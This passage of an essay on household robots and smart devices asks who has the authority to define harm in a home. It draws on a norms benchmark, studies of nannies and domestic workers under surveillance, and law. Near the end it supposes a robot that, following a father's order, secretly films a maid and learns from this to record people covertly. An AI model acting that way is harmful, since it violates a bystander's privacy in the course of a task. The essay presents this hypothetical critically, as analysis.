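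A model might do well in this week because it had read about Korean customs in training. To check, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that children ate before elders, for instance. Seven leading models had passed these episodes 57 times in total under the original rules, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed under the reversed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, handed an object to an elder with both hands under one rule and with one hand under the other. In the single failure, Gemini 4 Argon ran out of steps because it kept searching its memory, so the failure doesn't show that it preferred the usual custom.

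This is strong evidence that current models can follow a particular family's rule even when it departs from custom. If a family tells such a machine about the hall light, it will probably remember and comply. But the robot received every rule before it needed it, so the result doesn't show whether models can discover rules themselves. Before each episode, the robot received a history in which it had always behaved correctly, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues also caution that the week covers only one family's customs, and that real people may react differently from simulated ones.

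Other parts of the benchmark do involve some inference. The robot has to recognise a resident's routine after seeing it at least twice, and to understand that a sarcastic remark about how much room it has made means it should move a box. When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may make one low-risk attempt that it can undo, but it has to ask before throwing something away, changing a device's setting or touching anything private. The best models from six developers passed about 88% of the episodes with ambiguous instructions. Like asking about large general penalties, the rule for ambiguous instructions would protect the broken toy but not the family with the hallway light, because nobody has given the robot an instruction about the light.

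Kim and colleagues list four other recent benchmarks that test social norms, among them EgoNormia and RobotEQ. A test of norms that most people share can't show whether a machine can discover a rule peculiar to one home. To test that, researchers could keep the reversed Seollal family but withhold its rules. The robot would watch a few meals, ask questions if it chose to, and then serve a meal itself. It would serve Grandpa first if it relied on what it had read about Korea, and could learn to serve the children first only by watching the family or asking.

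## Who has the authority to say what counts as harm?

A machine that learns a household's rules needs somebody to teach it, and the people in a home often disagree. Louise and Henry fought over a heating system, and in many Danish homes the man who installed the devices also decided how they worked. *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) argues that automation can give control over heating, cleaning and access to the house to whoever manages the digital household, possibly a landlord or a service provider. The paper also cites Aagaard's finding that in many of the homes she visited, everyone who wanted control had it. That is reassuring about couples, who can argue as equals, but less so about people paid to work in the home, who have more to lose from an argument.

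### Nannies and cameras

Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, interviewed 25 nannies, au pairs and babysitters in the United States in late 2019. All were women, and 22 had worked in homes with indoor cameras switched on. Many accepted that parents want to check on their children, and objected more to what some employers did with the pictures. One woman left a family who constantly watched the cameras and texted her about things they would do differently. Another lost a job over something the cameras had recorded. She called this the "official excuse" and thought the family really minded that she wasn't a Christian.

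Other nannies liked the cameras because, if a child fell and bruised her head, the recording would prove that the nanny hadn't caused it. The same footage could protect one worker and get another fired, so a robot that simply penalised itself for recording people would miss much of what these women cared about.

The nannies gave three reasons why parents might be entitled to decide about cameras: it is their house, they are the employer, and the children are theirs. Very few nannies thought they could set conditions, and none had actively helped choose a camera's settings. One worked for families who had offered to take the cameras down if she objected, but she still thought the settings were up to the parents.

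The interviews accidentally revealed a distinction between permission and consent. When the researchers asked whether parents should get a nanny's "permission" to install cameras, most said no, but some of them still thought that parents needed her "consent". Permission suggests that the nanny has a say over someone else's house, whereas consent concerns only what happens to her. A bystander can have the authority to say that a device harms her without having authority over the home.

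But parents may not hear about the harm. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues, 2025) compared the same nannies with 16 parents who employed nannies. Some parents assumed that a nanny who asked nothing about cameras either expected them or didn't care. Many of the nannies had kept quiet for fear of looking as if they had something to hide. Most of the parents said they wouldn't have found a question suspicious, but few had realised that a nanny might worry about this.

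Nannies' silence about smart speakers and televisions was a better sign that they didn't object. Most were fairly comfortable with these devices because nobody had bought them to watch the nanny. A nanny may therefore stay silent out of fear in one case and indifference in another, and even an employer who talks to the nanny every day may not be able to tell which.

Newer cameras also classify what they record. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. Some who lived with their employers feared that an alert about a crying baby would be used to judge their work, since the log could show how quickly they had responded. Alerting the parents is part of the camera's task, but the record of the nanny's response time is a side effect for her. One worker, who discovered that her employer's smart speaker still stored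 data about her predecessor, asked, "If her name is still stored, what about mine?"

Several workers said their placement agencies sided with employers. One said agencies charged 20% to 30% of the first month's salary but rarely considered the workers' interests. The study reports only the workers' side, since the researchers didn't interview employers or agencies, or inspect any devices.

Both groups of workers gave their interviews in English. About 28% of domestic childcare workers in the United States are immigrants, and Bernd and colleagues point out that people with insecure immigration status may be less likely to take part in research. The workers who risk the most by objecting are probably also the hardest for researchers to reach.

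### Domestic workers in Jordan

Most domestic workers in Jordan are women from countries such as Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. For *Examining Power Dynamics and User Privacy in Smart Technology Use Among Jordanian Households*, Albayaydh and Flechais (2023) interviewed eight of these workers, seven heads of households that used smart devices, seven technology policy makers (whom they call regulators), three labour law experts and five human rights activists.

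These accounts describe four levels of authority in a Jordanian home. The head of the family, usually the father, has the most, followed by the family members who hire domestic workers or run the devices, then visitors, and then the workers. One head of household said that families must tell visitors about cameras and do not record visitors. A worker said that families don't discuss the devices with workers at all. Custom protects guests but not maids from the same camera, although both are bystanders.

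The workers had few ways to object. One stuck chewing gum over the camera of a television the family had put in her room. Another asked for higher pay for working around devices, and the family refused. According to the activists, foreign workers who end their contracts early must repay what it cost to recruit them, and the labour law experts described employers who confiscate passports. If a worker in that position puts up with a camera, her tolerance is poor evidence that it does her no harm. The workers wanted to agree with families on when, where and how the devices would be used, and didn't expect them to switch everything off.

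Eight workers are too few to show how common these conditions are. The researchers did all the interviews online, and 23 of the 30 were in English, which probably excluded some of the most isolated workers. But an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Exploring Bystanders' Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes in Jordan*, drew on 20 other interviews with workers and employers and also found that many employers did not tell workers about their devices. According to Bernd and colleagues' summary of that study, some employers kept quiet on purpose, while others assumed the workers already knew.

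### How a machine learns to overlook someone

A robot that learns from its owner can make the same mistake as these employers. Suppose a household robot runs every day, films each room as it tidies, and has a penalty for filming people. It adjusts the penalty's weight by Overman and Bayati's rule, with a target of complaints after 5% of runs. As before, each complaint raises the weight by 0.095 and each run without one lowers it by 0.005. The family don't mind the camera, but their cleaner, who comes on Fridays, minds it very much. She has no account on the robot and doesn't want to seem difficult.

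In 20 weeks the robot completes 140 runs without a complaint, so the weight falls by 0.7. If the cleaner had complained every Friday, it would have risen by 1.3:

20 × 0.095 − 120 × 0.005 = 1.3

The robot starts with a weight of 2 and ends at 1.3 if she stays silent or 3.3 if she complains. The proven limit on average loss doesn't help her if she stays silent, because the rule uses only reported losses.

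A complaint button for bystanders would not fully solve the problem. If the cleaner comes once a month and presses the button every time, the robot receives one complaint in about 30 runs, or 3.3%, which is below the family's target of 5%. The rate is low because the rule counts all runs, and she is present for few of them. The weight therefore falls by 0.05 a month, even though the robot films her against her wishes on every visit.

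If the designer kept a separate average for each person, the cleaner's complaint rate would be 100% and the weight applied to her would rise quickly. But the robot would have to recognise her, and a woman who dislikes being filmed may object even more to the robot storing a description of her face. Albayaydh and Flechais suggest that devices could use AI to identify bystanders and then hide or delete their data, which raises the same difficulty.

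One Jordanian head of household pointed out that devices ask only their administrator for consent, so the administrator in effect agrees on behalf of everyone else. In a later project, *Co-Designing a Mobile App for Bystander Privacy Protection in Jordanian Smart Homes*, Albayaydh and Flechais used an experimental app to explore how people might discuss and resolve such problems. An app could let a worker state a preference, but it would matter only if her employer respected it.

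### Whose idea of the family?

A law could require every household robot to tell people when it is recording and to count complaints from anyone in the home. Critics could object that such rules treat each family member as having separate rights, and so impose one culture's idea of the family on homes where a father or grandmother decides for everyone. One Jordanian regulator argued that no law that undermined a household's freedom could be adopted.

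In interviews with people in the United States and Saudi Arabia, Alsiyat, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that cultural expectations influenced privacy tensions (*Smart Spaces, Private Lives*). The middle-class Chinese families who unplugged their speakers at festivals mostly treated privacy as something the family had as a whole. A law requiring a private account for every member would change how such a family lives. The objection is strong against a rule of that kind because outsiders would have little basis for claiming that the family was better off.

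The case for deferring to local culture is weaker against a rule that employers must tell workers about cameras, because Jordanians disagree about what their own customs require. One regulator said of monitoring workers, "In my social culture and in Islam it is not allowed." Other regulators described the culture as autocratic and patriarchal. Bernd and colleagues report that some workers in the earlier Jordanian study expected employers not to hide devices because Islam forbids violating others' privacy. A disclosure rule would therefore enforce one account of Jordanian custom while conflicting with another. Many of the workers also come from other countries, so leaving the matter to the family's culture would ignore the worker's.

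The devices are designed for a family in which one administrator decides for everybody. Albayaydh and Flechais found that in many Jordanian homes the head of the family isn't the administrator. A son who set up the cameras may therefore control them, even though custom gives that control to his father. A government that declines to regulate devices out of respect for tradition would still leave families with a manufacturer's choice of who is in control.

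Workers in the United States, the UK and Jordan wanted similar things, above all to know which devices monitored them and why. This suggests that the wish for disclosure isn't specific to one culture, although the evidence is limited. Ruba Abu-Salma worked on both the American and the British studies, and all the teams asked people directly about privacy, which may have made the answers more alike.

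### What makers know about households

Manufacturers have authority over a home before anyone in it gives an instruction, because they choose the default settings. In *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft between February and April 2025 about how they use this authority. They worked on Alexa, Nest products and Azure IoT, a Microsoft platform for connected devices. Nineteen were designers or user researchers and ten were developers or AI engineers. Most of the interviewees' work was for India and the UK.

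The study distinguishes between "rights" and "rites". Rights here are the organisation's obligations, such as laws, safety standards and company policy, rather than the residents' rights. Rites are a household's cultural norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect. For example, policy required one product to announce that it was recording. The team kept the announcement but softened it so that it wouldn't interrupt a conversation. A practitioner said of such rules that "how it shows up at home is a design decision". A gentler announcement may please the family, who already know about the recording, but a visitor who needs the warning is more likely to miss it.

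Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this work as a cycle with three stages. Before release, practitioners shape people's expectations through the product's default settings, its tone and how much it may do without asking. They then calibrate the product in use by watching for signs of discomfort, such as hesitation or long silences, and adjusting its timing or freedom to act. When the product has overstepped, they fix any fault, which one practitioner called easy, and also repair the relationship by admitting what happened and changing the design.

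Practitioners also have to manage tensions that no setting permanently resolves. The same offer of help can seem caring in one home and intrusive in another, and a device that adapts to people can make them feel watched. Common responses include making actions reversible, giving people a way to refuse, and asking for consent in stages. One practitioner described an assistant that came to feel "pushy" over several releases although nothing had broken. A team can therefore lose its original restraint without ever deciding to.

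Suppose a company sells a motion-activated hallway light, and Orthodox Jewish customers complain that it switches on when they walk past on the Sabbath. The company could apologise and add a Sabbath schedule to every light in its next update. The first families would already have had their Sabbath breached, as they would with a machine that learned only from their complaints. But the company's update can prevent the same problem in thousands of other homes, while a rule learned in one home can't help the others unless somebody passes it on.

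The main limitation is that Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed no residents. Practitioners learn about households through support requests, incident reports, usage data and user research, most of which favour people who have an account. One practitioner said that extended silence sometimes "says more than feedback forms" and took it as a sign that the device had reached a boundary, whereas the American parents took their nannies' silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. Both were guessing, and the device's maker was further removed from the household than the parents were.

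The idea of a household's "rites" also doesn't settle whose rites they are when a father and daughter disagree, or a family and their cleaner. The study doesn't test whether teams that follow the cycle cause fewer harms. It draws on large companies with established compliance departments, and most interviews took place on corporate campuses, where employees may have been inclined to describe their work favourably. In a later study from Jordan, Albayaydh and Flechais conducted 44 interviews with families and domestic workers as well as device designers and business leaders. This range of participants makes it easier to see where makers misunderstand a home.

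### Gaps that no designer can fill

Even a maker that interviewed everyone would miss some situations. Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to machines, comparing a machine's reward to the contract between an employer and a worker. A perfect contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation.

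Nobody can write such a contract for anything complicated. People fail to imagine some situations, and leave out others because thinking them through would take too much effort. They also omit conditions a court couldn't verify. They leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate or let a judge decide once the facts are known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for nearly all of these reasons. Negative side effects correspond to the situations nobody thought of, and a scoring rule that engineers can't get a machine to learn corresponds to a condition a court can't verify. They conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

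Human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply implied terms. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't mention rotten peas, but neither side expects the buyer to pay for them. Similarly, somebody hired to carry a box across a room will walk around a vase without being told to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can fill gaps in the same way, by connecting an incomplete instruction with the norms around it.

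This suggests a division of authority for household AI in which the maker specifies what it can foresee, the household adds its own terms, and outside norms cover the rest. This division looks more practical now than it did in 2018, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider proper. They can probably supply the rule about the vase in most homes.

Implied terms depend on a shared background, however. A farmer and a merchant both know the customs of the pea trade, but the Colemans and their building's management company had no shared custom about hallway lights on the Sabbath. A machine looking for the implied term would have found two, and by choosing between them it would have ruled on the dispute.

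A cleaner also isn't a party to the bargain between the maker and the owner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include other people affected by a machine among those whose values matter, but a contract that suits two parties perfectly can still harm a third. They also draw on a result from economics that combining different people's interests into one coherent measure requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Whatever that judgement is, the machine will conflict with somebody's values.

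When a judge fills a gap, either side can present its case. If a robot fills the gap by itself, the people affected need a way to learn what it decided and to challenge it.

### Local standards and a common minimum

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that any single set of values could guide AI everywhere. They criticise the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which conventions and institutions hold together communities with different norms. On this view, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for the community it is in. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, though they state that the opinions are their own.

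One proposal sets out four design principles: contextual grounding, community customisation, continual adaptation and polycentric governance (several authorities sharing control). For household AI, this could mean that an Orthodox Jewish family's lights follow different rules from their neighbours', and that care home staff decide whether a robot may lift residents. The family and the staff could each revise their rules as their customs changed. This approach fits what ethnographers have seen in homes much better than a universal penalty for side effects does.

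Leibo and colleagues also argue that people can't easily tell which of their own rules are essential and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind can bring the same punishment. This is a problem for any plan in which makers enforce the "important" rules and leave the rest to families. A rule about hallway lights may seem trivial compared with a rule about burns, but not to an Orthodox Jewish family.

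The theory works less well inside a home, which can contain several communities at once. Leibo and colleagues know that norms affect outsiders, and discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. But their main test of success is whether people manage to live together without destructive conflict. They accept that a society can be stable while many of its members only act as if they agree, because they are coerced or out of habit. The same is true of a household. The Jordanian worker with the chewing gum avoided a confrontation, so an observer looking only for open conflict would have found none.

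A local custom has more authority over people who can argue about it or leave. A migrant worker whose visa or debt ties her to one family can do neither, so the custom's survival in that home doesn't show that she accepts it. This is the best reason for protections that apply in every home. Leibo and colleagues, who deny that "anything goes", think diverse societies rely on some widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, even though people in particular societies created those norms and still dispute how to apply them. The activists in Jordan went further and called data protection a fundamental human right. A government could adopt the same minimum protections on either view.

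Household workers' requests suggest what protections the rules could include. Employers would tell everyone who works in a home which devices record them and why. Workers would have somewhere private to rest and a way to complain without going through their employer. Makers or employers would delete a worker's data after she left. These protections and the rules against injury and fire would still leave families free to decide who eats first, where the robot may drive and whether the lights may change on a Friday night.

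Even a minimum this small has drawbacks. Many of the American parents thought a law banning cameras from people's own homes would be wrong, and only a handful said the law should require disclosure. Some nannies understood why a parent would want a camera, since a nanny who is alone with a child has all the power. An employer who has to disclose a camera might fail to catch an abusive carer, although a carer who knows about the camera may be less likely to hurt the child. Both nannies and parents thought that letting nannies delete recordings would cause problems. Some nannies preferred automatic time limits on storage, which would protect their privacy without letting anyone remove evidence selectively.

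### What the law covers

Current law provides part of this minimum. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies that collect personal data, including the makers of connected devices, but it exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities. A company that stores a recording of a guest's voice therefore needs a legal basis to do so, but a host who plays the recording to friends at home may be exempt.

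The exemption has limits. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street. How the exemption applies to a nanny is less clear, because her employer's private home is also her workplace.

Albayaydh and Flechais found that neither the GDPR nor American data protection laws explicitly address the privacy of bystanders in smart homes. When they wrote, Jordan had no general data protection law, and its labour law did not specify whether a smart home counts as a home or a workplace. Jordan passed a data protection law later in 2023, but they had expected it not to cover data collection inside the home. Employment law can help if people use it. British employers must give workers a written statement of their main terms, but workers told He and colleagues that contracts used vague words such as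 "CCTV", which could cover a camera that recognises sounds and behaviour.

Product safety law gives manufacturers more definite duties. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, most of which is due to apply from January 2027, requires them to assess and reduce risks before they sell a machine. It aims to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. It excludes many household appliances, which fall under separate EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so a robot vacuum and a humanoid robot may have to comply with different laws.

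ISO 13482, an international standard first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary, but a maker can use it to help show that a robot is safe.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves to the household |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies need a legal basis for using personal data | Much of what residents do with recordings at home |
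| Machinery Regulation | Makers of covered machines assess and reduce safety risks | What objects and actions mean to the people there |
| ISO 13482 | Makers that adopt it follow set safety requirements for care robots | Who gives the robot its instructions |

These safety rules deal mainly with physical hazards. They would apply to a robot that crushes a finger, but not to one that drives over a prayer rug without leaving a mark. A company could comply with all three and still sell a light that keeps a family from using its hallway on the Sabbath.

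### State, maker, community and household

No one knows a home completely and also has no stake in its disputes. The four candidates for authority differ in what they fail to see and in who can challenge them.

| Authority | What it knows best | Whom it may neglect | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hazards that recur across many homes | People with rare customs, and migrants who can't vote | Anyone with a legal claim who can bear the cost and risk |
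| Maker | How the device works and how customers use it | People without an account | Mainly the customer |
| Community | Its own customs and the reasons for them | Dissenters and outsiders | Mainly its members |
| Household | Its own objects, routines and history | Children, guests and domestic workers | Anyone who can object without putting their place there at risk |

Suppose a nanny wants the nursery camera to stop recording when the baby isn't in the room. The parents could quickly agree, and they know best why they installed it. But the nanny would have to ask the people who can dismiss her and who benefit from the camera.

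A community might support a Filipino maid in an Amman household. A religious leader who teaches that hidden monitoring is wrong could influence a family more than a privacy notice would. But if the community thinks a household may do as it likes with its servants, an appeal to custom would only strengthen the employer's position. Disagreement within a community can also provide a kind of appeal, as when a family that dislikes one rabbi's ruling on an appliance follows another's. The maid cannot choose among the household's authorities in this way.

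The maker could solve the nanny's problem for thousands of workers with one setting. But it has little reason to add one if only parents buy cameras and write reviews, and it may never hear from the nanny. If it does add the setting, who can switch it on will matter as much as the setting itself.

A government can't know what happens in this particular nursery, but it can require the parents to tell the nanny about the camera and make it unlawful to dismiss her for asking about it. She would then be in a better position to negotiate the details, which the law needn't specify. Such a law would help only if she knew about it and could safely rely on it, and a worker who risks deportation might not be able to do so.

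The law played a similar role in the disputes over Sabbath access in Bournemouth and New Jersey, where the residents who turned to it already knew what they needed. But most of them were owners or long-term residents who could organise, hire lawyers and wait, which a cleaner in the building can rarely do.

The four authorities can also disagree about the same instruction. Suppose a father tells the family's robot to film the maid with its recording light off. He owns the robot, and the rest of the household and the neighbours may support him. The robot will learn that the family wants it to record people secretly, unless the maker has made the light impossible to disable or the law forbids secret recording and somebody enforces it.
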